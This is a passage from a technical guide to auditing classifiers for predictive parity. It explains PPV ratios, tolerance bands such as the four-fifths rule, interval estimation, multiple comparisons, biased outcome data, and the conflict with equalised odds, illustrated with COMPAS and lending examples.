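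The direction of the finding depends on the formula. If the gaps of 5.0 to 1.2 points were for predictions of return, the algorithms would have flagged Black people wrongly more often, and the disparity would be against them. Joshi's discussion of the results fits the reading in the table, so the study probably measured that, but the formulas make this uncertain.

The test statistics for these gaps, which range from 14 to 44, look much too large. The study's counts suggest a standard error of roughly one percentage point for each gap. If so, the 5-point gap is real, but the two 1.2-point gaps could easily be due to chance. Joshi also publishes only the gaps, not the PPVs, so readers can't calculate the PPV ratios.

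### The band from 0.80 to 1.25

Exact parity is rare, so assessors need a tolerance. A popular one comes from American employment law. By default, the *fairmodels* software package (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) passes a model on a measure if the ratio between groups lies between 0.80 and 1.25, but users can change these limits. The package applies this band to five measures, including the PPV ratio.

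The lower limit comes from the four-fifths rule. Under US federal guidelines issued in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *The Fairness Field Guide* illustrates the rule with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1971 about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The guide gives selection rates of 6 per cent for Black employees and 58 per cent for white employees, a ratio of about 0.10. Even a ratio that low doesn't decide a case, because an employer may defend a requirement that is necessary for the job. Duke Power lost because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

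A ratio is easy to invert by mistake, as the guide's printed formula for the rule shows. It puts the majority group's selection rate on top and requires the result to be at least 0.80. With the figures from *Griggs*, the ratio would be 9.7 and the company would pass.

The rule that Wiśniewski and Biecek quote doesn't include the upper limit of 1.25. It always divides by the highest rate, so its ratio cannot exceed 1. An upper limit is needed when the denominator is the rate of a fixed reference group, and 1.25 is the inverse of 0.80. Using both limits is equivalent to inverting any ratio above 1 and then requiring the ratio to be above 0.80.

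Wiśniewski and Biecek acknowledge that the rule concerned selection rates and that each application may need its own limits, but they consider it a good guideline. There is good reason to hesitate before applying it to PPVs, because the rule was meant to detect a group that gets too few jobs, and a PPV ratio doesn't measure that. A lender could approve two people from group B and 200 from group A and still have a PPV ratio of 1.

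The band also allows larger relative differences in error rates when PPV is high. If a label is right 95 per cent of the time in group A and 90 per cent of the time in group B, the PPV ratio is 0.95, which is well inside the band. But the false discovery rates, the shares of labels that are wrong, are 5 per cent and 10 per cent, so a label in group B is twice as likely to be wrong. Group B's PPV could fall almost to 76 per cent and stay inside the band, although its false discovery rate would then be nearly five times group A's.

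The upper limit of 1.25 has no effect when the PPV in group A is above 0.80, because no PPV can exceed 1 and the ratio therefore can't reach the limit. For rare outcomes, the band becomes strict. If 4 per cent of a screening program's alarms are correct in one group and 3 per cent in the other, the ratio is 0.75 and the program fails over a difference of one percentage point.

The lender in the credit example passes for all three decisions, although its large loans go wrong twice as often in group B. COMPAS passes for both labels when defendants are compared by race but fails for high scores when they are compared by sex. Chouldechova states the tolerance as a difference, allowing the PPV for Black defendants to lie within a chosen distance of the 0.591 observed for white defendants. The ratio band would accept any PPV from 0.47 to 0.74 for Black defendants.

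### Ratios against differences

The law is unclear on whether to use a difference or a ratio. According to a survey quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), UK law mentions differences, the EU's Court of Justice puts more emphasis on ratios, and US courts mainly refer to selection rates. Žliobaitė, however, attributes the ratio to Britain's Sex Discrimination Act.

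In a survey of discrimination measures, Žliobaitė concludes that ratios "may easily be misleading" and recommends differences instead. Žliobaitė simulated data with a known amount of discrimination and checked how well each measure recovered it, averaging over 100 runs of 10,000 people. When favourable decisions were rare, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination in data that contained almost none. Ratios are also asymmetric, because all disparities against the protected group fall between 0 and 1, while those against the other group range from 1 to infinity.

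When 90 per cent of decisions were favourable and 90 per cent of people belonged to the protected group, the simple difference was near zero even for almost the worst possible discrimination. Žliobaitė therefore prefers a normalised difference, which divides the simple difference by its largest possible value at the overall rate of favourable decisions.

These results concern decision rates and apply only partly to PPVs. PPV ratios are also lopsided, but folding the ratio or taking its logarithm corrects this. PPV ratios exaggerate small gaps when PPVs are low, as in the screening example. When PPVs are high, they instead make large differences in error look small.

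Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for using ratios rather than differences. A gap of one percentage point is trivial if the two groups' risks are 51 and 50 per cent, but if they are 2 and 1 per cent, one group faces twice the risk. The ratio is 1.02 in the first case and 2 in the second. Than's formula divides the other way and would give 0.98 and 0.5. Than adds that ratios mean the same thing in every field, that epidemiologists already use them as "relative risk", and that no limit on a difference can guarantee a limit on a ratio unless the underlying risk is known.

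Than proposes a floor for the denominator because ratios become erratic when both risks are tiny. If the denominator falls below a chosen value, that value replaces it, which keeps comparisons between two negligible risks from producing alarming numbers.

This is a strong argument for ratios of harms, but PPV measures success. Applied to predictive parity, Than's reasoning supports dividing the false discovery rates instead. When those rates are 5 and 10 per cent, one is double the other, but the PPV ratio of 0.95 makes the groups look similar. The gap is five percentage points whether the assessor subtracts PPVs or false discovery rates, so using a difference avoids having to choose between them.

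The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared five face recognition algorithms using published true positive rates. On white faces, one algorithm was right for 76.7 per cent of women and 86.2 per cent of men, and another for 95.8 and 98.8 per cent. By the difference between the two rates, the second algorithm was the least biased of the five and the first was the most biased. By the ratio of women's to men's error rates, the second was the most biased, at 3.46, and the first the least, at 1.69. Dividing women's success rates by men's gives 0.97 for the second and 0.89 for the first, so the second again appears less biased.

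The same conflict can arise when a lender improves its classifier. Suppose an update cuts the share of large loans that are mistakes from 10 to 2 per cent in group A and from 20 to 8 per cent in group B. The difference between the PPVs shrinks from ten points to six, and their ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.94. But a large loan in group B is now four times as likely to be a mistake as one in group A, up from twice as likely. Borrowers in both groups are better off, though group A has gained proportionally more. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the two PPVs, but they can't recover the PPVs from the ratio alone.

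## Estimating the ratio from data

An assessor usually has only a sample of predictions, and a different sample would have given a different ratio. Estimation therefore includes judging how far the ratio might be from its true value. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the groups, the reference group, the classes, the threshold and the method for the interval before seeing any results.
2. Run the classifier on people who played no part in its training and whose true classes are on record.
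3. For each class and group, count the people who received the label (n) and those who truly belong to the class (c).
4. Divide c by n to get each PPV, then divide each group's PPV by the reference group's.
5. Calculate an interval for each ratio, and widen it if there are many ratios.
6. Publish the counts next to the ratios and intervals.

The last step lets readers check everything else. ProPublica's eight counts, for example, are enough to calculate the COMPAS ratios and their intervals.

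### When a group never receives a label

If no one in a group receives a label, n is zero and the PPV is undefined. The assessor should report it as undefined, with the count of zero, because entering 0 would mean that the label was always wrong and entering 1 would mean that it was always right. Some software returns a number by default. For example, the precision function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, returns 0 with a warning.

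Leaving the class out is no better, because a lender could then pass by approving nobody from group B. Overall predictive parity can't be tested for a label that one group never receives. The assessor should look at selection rates instead, because the absence of that label may itself be the disparity. The problem becomes more common as groups get smaller. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) credits Molina and Loiseau with pointing out that small subgroups may receive only some of the possible predictions.

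### An interval for the ratio

The standard interval uses the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios are lopsided and their logarithms are roughly symmetrical. If R is the ratio of group B's PPV to group A's, the standard error of log R is approximately:

SE = √(1/c_B − 1/n_B + 1/c_A − 1/n_A)

Dividing and multiplying R by exp(1.96 × SE) gives the two ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose a label is right for 450 of the 500 people who receive it in group A and 40 of the 50 in group B. The PPVs are 0.90 and 0.80, and their ratio is 0.89. The standard error of the log ratio is √(0.0050 + 0.0002) = 0.072, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.77 to 1.02. This interval contains both 1 and 0.80, so the data are consistent with parity and also with a breach of the four-fifths limit.

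About 96 per cent of the variance comes from group B, so more data on group A would hardly help. If group B had 500 labels and 400 were right, the ratio would still be 0.89, but the interval would be 0.84 to 0.94, which excludes both values.

A ratio close to 1 should also be reported with an interval. In the example from *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, 32 of 36 positive predictions are correct in one group and 38 of 43 in the other, which gives a ratio of 1.01 with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. The study's own experiments use a single split of each dataset and report PPV gaps without intervals, although the smallest dataset has only 131 students, about 39 of them in the test set.

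For COMPAS, with white defendants as the reference group, the interval for the ratio is 0.998 to 1.136 for the higher-risk label and 0.87 to 0.96 for the low-risk label. The low-risk gap is clear because its interval excludes 1, but the higher-risk interval barely includes 1, so that gap is borderline. Different tests can disagree about a borderline gap, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* found this one too large to attribute to chance.

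The formula is unreliable when counts are very small. If a label is right for five people out of five, that group adds nothing to the standard error, as if its PPV were known exactly. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose using a large-sample formula if every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. The Bayesian method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the counts. It draws many sets of rates from the result, calculates the fairness measure for each and takes the middle 95 per cent of the values. When five out of five are right, the interval for the PPV runs from 0.54 to nearly 1. Ferrara and colleagues tested the approach on selection rates and true positive rates, but it works for any measure built from the same table of counts.

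In the example of 40 out of 50, group B has only ten wrong labels, so the Bayesian interval is the one to use under this rule. It runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.99 and, unlike the first interval, narrowly excludes parity. The evidence against parity is therefore borderline, and an assessor who chose the method after seeing both intervals could report either conclusion.

A group can be too small for even the most extreme result to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90 per cent of all people receive a negative prediction, a group whose members all receive one needs at least 35 members for its disadvantage to be significant. A similar calculation applies to PPVs. If 90 per cent of positive labels are correct in a large reference group, the chance that 35 positive labels are all correct in another group with the same PPV is about 2.5 per cent. A group with fewer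 positive labels therefore can't have a significantly higher PPV, even if every label is correct.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. The assessor randomly draws people from each group's test data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original group. The assessor then recalculates the PPVs and their ratio, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the ratios form the interval. For PPVs of 450 out of 500 and 40 out of 50, the interval is about 0.76 to 1.01, close to the formula's result.

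*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early warning systems, used 5,000 resamples for each of its 216 intervals. It kept each trained model fixed, so the intervals show how much the results could vary with the people in the test set, but not with retraining. The audit reported that uncertainty mattered most for people of unknown gender, because the test set included only 42 of them.

Small groups are a problem for the bootstrap too, because a resample may contain nobody with the label, which leaves the ratio undefined. If two people in a group of 42 have the label, about 13 per cent of resamples will include neither of them. The bootstrap also doesn't help with the group that had five right out of five, because every resample that includes anyone with the label will again have a PPV of 1.

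### Correcting for many comparisons

With K classes and G groups, there are K(G − 1) ratios to the reference group, so three classes and four groups give nine. If the classifier had perfect parity and the nine estimates were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude 1 would be 37%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For nine ratios, 5 per cent becomes 0.56 per cent, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.77, which widens the interval from 0.77 to 1.02 to 0.73 to 1.09. Even two classes and two groups need a correction, because overall predictive parity involves two comparisons, one of PPVs and one of NPVs.

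Bonferroni's method is often stricter than necessary, because results for overlapping groups tend to be correlated. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a bootstrap to set bounds that hold for many subgroups at once. A rescaled version gives more useful bounds overall but looser ones for the largest subgroups.

These corrections guard against false findings of disparity. An assessor who wants to show that every ratio lies within a tolerance band doesn't need a correction, because the claim already requires every interval to fall inside the band.

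### What happens when classes are merged

Many fairness tools accept only two classes, so assessors often pick one class and merge the others. Grazioso and colleagues tested how this affects several fairness measures, including predictive parity, on two datasets. They divided the people in the first, a set of US census records called Adult, into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The second dataset covers 4,424 students who dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled.

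They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict the three classes. They split each dataset into ten parts, or folds, and for each fold they trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that one. To compute the "native" measure, they found the largest PPV gap between any two groups for any class in each fold, then averaged the ten gaps. For the one-versus-rest measure, they used the same predictions but compared PPVs for one class at a time.

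| Data and groups | Smallest group | One class against the rest | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 32.5% | 0.038 to 0.046 | 0.065 |
| Adult, race | 14.0% | 0.033 to 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Adult, sex and race | 6.2% | 0.093 to 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Students, gender | 35.2% | 0.049 to 0.107 | 0.145 |
| Students, international status | 2.5% | 0.123 to 0.309 | 0.416 |
| Students, both | 0.7% | 0.328 to 0.528 | 0.633 |

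The native figure is higher in every row, and Grazioso and colleagues conclude that merging classes usually hides disparities. That conclusion needs qualifying for predictive parity, because merging predictions can't change the PPV of the class that stays separate. A student labelled "dropout" keeps that label, and its correctness doesn't change. Each one-versus-rest figure is therefore the native gap for its class. An assessor who calculates only one of the three may miss the largest gap, but calculating them all finds every gap.

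But the native figure is higher than the largest of the three, because it is the average of the largest gap in each fold. If the same class had the largest gap in every fold, the native figure for Adult by sex would be 0.046. It is 0.065, so the class with the largest gap must have varied between folds. Taking the maximum before averaging, rather than after, accounts for the difference of 0.019, or 29 per cent of the native figure.

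Merging classes before training produces a different classifier. Grazioso and colleagues also trained two-class models. On the Adult dataset, the gaps between the sexes ranged from 0.020 to 0.065, depending on which class they kept separate.

### How much of the largest gaps could be noise

Taking a maximum exaggerates disparities in general. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. The estimated gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average in every setting, even when the model performed equally well for all groups. The exaggeration grew as the groups got smaller.

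A rough calculation shows how this affects Adult. Each fold has about 4,500 people, and the published selection gaps indicate roughly how many men and women received each label. If the PPVs for men and women were truly equal for all three classes, the native figure would still average about 0.04. For the label "low income with more education", chance alone would give an average gap of about 0.02. The actual gap is 0.046, so part of it is probably real. For the high-income label, which few women received, chance alone would give about 0.036, and the actual gap is 0.039.

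The student figures are much weaker evidence. International men make up 0.68 per cent of the students, which is about 30 people, or three per fold, spread over three labels. If only one of them receives a label, the group's PPV for that label is either 0 or 1. If the label's true PPV is 0.73 in every group, which is about the classifier's average, the expected gap between that one person and a large group is 0.39, and taking the maximum over classes and pairs of groups raises it further. A native figure of 0.633 could therefore arise without any real disparity, but 30 people are too few to tell whether there is one.

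Adding synthetic students to the training data barely changed this figure, which became 0.634, and left the test folds with the same few international men. Adding up the counts from all ten folds before calculating PPVs would help more. Each student appears in exactly one test fold, so all the members of each group would be counted together, although the result would describe ten slightly different models rather than one.

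With many groups, one can also measure the variance of the PPVs across groups instead of the largest gap. Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from this variance to remove the part expected from chance. Bootstrap intervals need a larger correction because resampling adds more noise. In their simulations of groups with equal performance, uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance, while intervals with the larger correction contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult dataset, their correction removed a disparity in true positive rates across race and age groups that had appeared certain. The method doesn't correct the largest gap, so it can't correct the native figures in the table.

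### Outcomes that nobody observed

An interval accounts only for sampling error. If outcomes are missing or wrong more often for some people than for others, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong ratio.

A lender can learn whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted only if they borrow elsewhere. Suppose it refuses 100 people in each group, and 70 in each would have defaulted, so its refusals are equally reliable. Other lenders then accept 20 of the refused applicants from each group. In group A they choose at random, and 14 default. In group B they choose the safest applicants, and 8 default. The lender's refusals seem to have been right 70 per cent of the time in group A and 40 per cent in group B, so the estimated ratio of B to A is 0.57, although the true ratio is 1.

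The same process can hide a gap. If 80 of the refused applicants in group A would have defaulted and 60 in group B, the true ratio is 0.75. But if other lenders pick the safer applicants from group A and a random selection from group B, 12 of the 20 borrowers may default in each group, and the ratio will seem to be 1.

The assessor can calculate how much the missing outcomes matter by assuming first that none of them were correct refusals, then that all of them were. In the first example, 80 outcomes are missing in each group, so the share of correct refusals could be anywhere from 14 to 94 per cent in group A and from 8 to 88 per cent in group B. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.09 to 6.3. The lender could estimate the ratio properly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, although some of those loans would go unpaid.

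### Outcomes that record enforcement

Sometimes an outcome is recorded for everyone but measures the wrong thing. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on behaviour. Suppose a program flags 100 people in each group as high risk, and 60 of them in each group reoffend. If police arrest 60 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 90 per cent in group B, the data will show 36 reoffenders in group A and 54 in group B. The measured PPV ratio is then 1.5, although the high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups. If instead 75 of the flagged people reoffend in group A and 50 in group B, the same arrest rates produce 45 arrests in each group, so the measured ratio is 1 when the true ratio is 0.67.

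Heavier enforcement also makes a low-risk label look less reliable. If 20 of 100 people with that label reoffend in each group, the true NPV is 0.80 in both, but the measured NPV is 0.88 in group A and 0.82 in group B. Unequal enforcement pushes the ratio for the high-risk label above 1 and the ratio for the low-risk label below 1, a pattern also found in COMPAS.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed a way to check how such assumptions affect a finding of bias. They applied it to two criminal justice datasets and found that even small biases in the recorded outcomes can cast doubt on a conclusion.

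We can run a simple version of this check on ProPublica's counts if we assume that every arrest reflects a real offence and that, within each race, police catch the same share of reoffenders whatever their label. The gap for the higher-risk label would then disappear if white reoffenders were 6 per cent less likely than Black reoffenders to be arrested, and the gap for the low-risk label if they were 18 per cent less likely. Under these assumptions, unequal enforcement could easily explain either gap alone, but no single difference in arrest rates removes both, so unequal enforcement can't fully explain the departure from overall predictive parity.

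### What current software computes

The R package *fairmetrics*, documented by Gao, Smith and colleagues (2025) in *Fairness Evaluation Metrics with Confidence Intervals*, comes closest to the procedure above for two classes. It calculates the PPV and NPV for two groups, with their differences and ratios, and by default uses 2,500 bootstrap resamples for the confidence intervals. A separate function for "conditional use accuracy equality" covers both labels at once but returns only differences. The package applies Bonferroni's correction to equalised odds, but its manual mentions none for this function.

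Grazioso and colleagues have released a Python library with almost the same name, FairMetrics, which handles any number of classes and groups. It measures predictive parity as the largest difference in PPV, and their paper gives neither intervals nor a rule for undefined PPVs.

Predictive parity is less prominent in other tools. Fairlearn's guide *Common fairness metrics* covers selection rates and error rates but not PPVs, though it warns about small groups and multiple comparisons. Fairlearn users can calculate PPVs by passing a precision function to its general tool for comparing groups. The measures in Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification* also compare only selection and error rates.

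An assessor with more than two classes can still use the R package by coding each class in turn as 1 and the rest as 0, since this doesn't change the chosen class's PPV. Each run compares one group with the reference group, and the assessor can apply Bonferroni's correction by lowering the significance level. But with nine comparisons, only about seven of the 2,500 resamples would lie beyond each end of the interval, so the assessor should also use more resamples.

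## Testing for conflict with equalised odds

Equalised odds, also called separation, is the standard that ProPublica applied to COMPAS. With two classes, it requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. When base rates differ, almost no imperfect classifier can meet both this standard and predictive parity exactly. An assessor can estimate how serious the conflict will be before anyone builds a classifier, using only the base rates and the classifier's likely error rates.

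### From the two-by-two table to the identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people who belong to the positive class and (1 − p)N who don't. If TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates, the classifier produces TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. The PPV is the number of true positives divided by the number of positive labels, and N cancels out:

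PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published, with one minus the false negative rate in place of TPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, only the first factor on the right can differ, and it depends on the base rate. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate.

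The same identity is easier to interpret when written in odds:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The left side is the odds that a positive label is right. The right side is the product of two terms. The first is the odds, before any prediction, that a member of the group belongs to the positive class. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive label changes those odds. For the 60 orange loan applicants, the odds of repayment were 40 to 20, or 2, and the likelihood ratio was 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. Their product is 3.5, which is the ratio of the 28 true positives to the 8 false positives.

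Equalised odds makes the likelihood ratio the same in every group. A positive label then multiplies each group's odds of the outcome by the same number, so groups that start with different odds end with different odds, and therefore different PPVs. This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the predictions were made, so it also applies to human judgement, as Miconi (2017) points out in *The impossibility of “fairness”*.

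### The COMPAS figures

In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The identity shows how these base rates would affect two hypothetical classifiers, one with equal error rates across the two groups and one with equal PPVs.

| Held equal in both groups | Result at a base rate of 51% | Result at a base rate of 39% |
|---|---|---|
| TPR of 0.70 and FPR of 0.30 | PPV 0.71, NPV 0.69 | PPV 0.60, NPV 0.78 |
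| PPV of 0.60 and TPR of 0.70 | FPR 0.49 | FPR 0.30 |

If the error rates are equal, a positive label is more reliable in the group with the higher base rate, and a negative label is more reliable in the other group. If the PPVs and true positive rates are equal instead, nearly half of the non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate get a high-risk label, compared with 30 per cent in the other group.

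COMPAS resembles the second classifier, although its true positive rates differ too. Chouldechova counts scores above 4 as high risk and gets the same error rates as ProPublica, including false positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica also published the likelihood ratios, which are 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The high-risk label was therefore stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants. This nearly made up for their lower starting odds of reoffending, which were 0.65, compared with 1.06 for Black defendants. Exactly equal PPVs would have required a larger difference between the likelihood ratios.

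Raising the cut-off to 7, as some critics proposed, lowers the false positive rates but leaves them unequal, at 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova adds that such a high cut-off fits poorly with estimates of the relative harm of the two kinds of error. Raising the cut-off means missing more reoffenders, and by those estimates missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

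Differing base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but it can take different forms. Chouldechova considers keeping the PPV for Black defendants at the white level of 0.591 while cutting their false positive rate to the white level. Their false negative rate would then rise from 28 per cent to around 70 per cent. Equalising the false negative rates instead would leave the false positive rates unequal. A third option is to give up equal PPVs and equalise both error rates, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in at least some cases.

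Differences in the defendants' records explain part of the imbalance. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Miconi compares the number of high-risk labels in each group with the number of reoffenders. There were 2,174 labels and 1,901 reoffenders among Black defendants, a ratio of 1.14, and 854 labels and 966 reoffenders among white defendants, a ratio of 0.88. A group's true positive rate is its PPV multiplied by this ratio. The PPVs were nearly equal, so Black defendants had the higher true positive rate.

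The base rates are probably too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in constructing the dataset inflated the share of reoffenders. Applying a cut-off to the screening dates lowers that share from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent of all defendants. The correction changes the PPV and NPV but has little effect on the error rates.

This follows from the odds form. Error rates are calculated separately for people who reoffend and people who don't, so they needn't change when the dataset contains fewer reoffenders. If these rates stayed the same, the odds that a positive label is right would fall in proportion to the base-rate odds, and the correction would lower the PPV across all defendants from 61 to about 52 per cent. The conflict remains as long as the corrected base rates for Black and white defendants still differ.

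### When both standards can hold

If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears. A classifier that meets equalised odds then has equal PPVs and NPVs, provided it uses both labels. A classifier can still fail either standard for other reasons.

A perfect classifier also avoids the conflict, because it meets both standards whatever the base rates. A classifier that is always wrong meets both standards too, since its PPV and NPV are 0 in every group, but reversing its labels would make it perfect.

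A classifier can meet both predictive parity and equalised odds without perfect prediction, even when base rates differ. If it makes no false positives, its PPV is 1 in every group, even if it misses many members of the positive class. If its true positive rate is also 0.70 in both groups and the base rates are 51 and 39 per cent, it meets predictive parity and equalised odds. But it fails overall predictive parity, because its NPVs are 0.76 and 0.84. Miconi's proof excludes this case by assuming that both kinds of error occur.

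Miconi also exempts "trivial" classifiers, which give everyone the same label. They meet equalised odds but hardly count as meeting predictive parity. If everyone receives the positive label, the PPV equals the base rate, so it differs between groups. If everyone receives the negative label, the PPV is undefined and the NPV differs.

Predictive parity can also hold alongside one of the two conditions of equalised odds, equal true positive rates. Miconi notes that a classifier could equalise the PPV, the true positive rate and the number of positive labels per true member, but would leave the false positive rate and the NPV unequal. The classifier with a PPV of 0.60 and a true positive rate of 0.70 in both groups is an example.

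### More than two classes

With many classes, equalised odds requires that members of each true class have the same chance of each label in every group. Grazioso and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that this is incompatible with full sufficiency under two conditions:

- The base rates differ, so at least one group has a larger or smaller share of some class than the population as a whole.
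- That group uses at least one label that members of every true class have some chance of receiving.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan had already proved the conflict on the stronger assumption that every combination of group, label and true class occurs.

The argument extends the odds form of Bayes' rule to pairs of classes. Among people with the label "urgent", for example, the odds that someone is an emergency case rather than a routine one equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Equalised odds makes the likelihood ratio the same in every group, and sufficiency makes the odds among people with the label the same. The odds in the whole group must therefore also be the same for every group. If this holds for every pair of classes, the groups have identical base rates, which contradicts the first condition.

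Proposition 4 concerns full sufficiency. Overall predictive parity is weaker, so it needs a separate argument. We derived the one below ourselves.

Let m(k, j) be the chance that a member of class j receives label k. Under equalised odds, these chances are the same in every group. Let v(k) be the PPV of label k, which is the same in every group under overall predictive parity. Let p(j) be the base rate of class j in one particular group. The share of that group with label k is the sum of m(k, j) × p(j) over all classes j, and the share with a correct label k is m(k, k) × p(k). The definition of the PPV then gives one equation for each label:

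m(k, k) × p(k) = v(k) × Σⱼ m(k, j) × p(j)

Only the base rates can vary between groups, so every group's base rates must solve the same system of linear equations. If each label is sometimes right, we can divide each equation by m(k, k) and write the system as p = Bp, where B is a matrix with no negative entries. If a chain of confusions links every class to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that only one set of base rates can solve the system, so both standards can hold only if the groups have identical base rates. Such a chain exists, for example, if the classifier sometimes labels routine cases urgent, urgent cases emergencies and emergencies routine.

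If the chain is broken, both standards may hold even though the base rates differ. Suppose that a classifier always recognises class 3 and never gives label 3 to anyone else, but mistakes 20 per cent of class 1 for class 2 and 20 per cent of class 2 for class 1. Group A has base rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and group B has base rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With 100 people in each group, the results are:

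| Label | Number in A | Correct in A | Number in B | Correct in B | PPV in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

The classifier meets equalised odds, overall predictive parity and full sufficiency. Proposition 4 doesn't apply because no label can go to members of all three classes. The exception depends on classes 1 and 2 being equally common within each group. If group B had base rates of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8, label 1 would be right 92 per cent of the time in that group, compared with 80 per cent in group A.

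Proposition 4 can also apply when overall predictive parity and equalised odds hold together. Suppose a classifier correctly labels everyone in class 1, but gives label 1 to 20 per cent of class 2 and 20 per cent of class 3, and makes no other mistakes. Group A has 40, 40 and 20 people in the three classes, and group B has 40, 20 and 40. In both groups, 52 people get label 1, which is right for 40 of them, and the other two labels are always right, so each label has the same PPV in both groups. But the 12 people wrongly given label 1 are 8 from class 2 and 4 from class 3 in group A, and 4 from class 2 and 8 from class 3 in group B, so sufficiency fails.

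An unbroken chain therefore guarantees a conflict, but a conflict can also occur when the chain is broken. For example, the two-class classifier with no false positives has a broken chain, yet its NPVs differ. Exact exceptions will be rare in practice because they require that some kinds of mistake never happen.

### Allowing small gaps

All these results concern exact equality, which few assessors demand. With a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups, base rates of 51 and 39 per cent lead to PPVs of 0.71 and 0.60. The ratio of the lower PPV to the higher is 0.85, which passes a lower limit of 0.80. The NPVs also pass, with a ratio of 0.88. COMPAS could have met equalised odds while keeping its PPVs within this tolerance. If Black defendants had had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would have been 0.70 against 0.59, a ratio of 1.19,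 which is below the upper limit of 1.25.

The odds form implies that if a classifier meets equalised odds and is better than guessing, the ratio of the lower PPV to the higher one lies between the ratio of the lower base rate to the higher one and 1. For example, if the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the PPV ratio can't be below 0.80, however weak the classifier is.

Predictive parity is harder to reconcile with equalised odds when outcomes are rare. With base rates of 4 and 2 per cent and the same error rates of 0.70 and 0.30, the PPVs are about 9 and 5 per cent and their ratio is 0.51. They fail the ratio limit but would pass a limit of five percentage points, since they differ by about four. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the PPVs pass the ratio limit but would fail the five-point limit, since they differ by 11 points.

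Greater accuracy helps under either tolerance. If the true positive rate rose to 0.90 and the false positive rate fell to 0.10, the PPVs at base rates of 51 and 39 per cent would be 0.90 and 0.85.

The conflict shrinks further if the error rates can also differ slightly. For example, if the group with a base rate of 51 per cent has true and false positive rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and the other group has rates of 0.80 and 0.20, their PPVs are 0.76 and 0.72. The groups then differ by no more than five percentage points on any of the three measures.

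Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compromise in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They took pairs of base rates and counted the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate that were arithmetically possible for both groups, with each rate rounded to a whole percentage. When they allowed no gaps between the groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. When they allowed gaps of up to five percentage points, the total rose to 36,796, and many of the new combinations were for groups with different base rates.

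The number of combinations still fell quickly as the base rates moved apart. With the five-point tolerance, there were 4,696 when both base rates were 50 per cent, 1,116 when they were 40 and 50 per cent, and 333 when they were 40 and 60 per cent. The level of the base rates mattered as well as the gap. Rates of 10 and 20 per cent allowed only 250 combinations, although the gap was the same as between 40 and 50 per cent. These counts depend on the rounding, so they are useful only for comparison.

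Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets, covering school results in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and employment and other outcomes in New York State. For each outcome and protected attribute, they asked whether they could select some number of people so that the three measures were nearly equal across groups and 70 per cent of the selections were correct. They could in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three failures involved a German test, for which 27 per cent of rural students and 9 per cent of urban students had a positive outcome. The method succeeded for travel time by race in New York, where the base rates differed even more, by nearly 21 percentage points, but were closer to 50 per cent.

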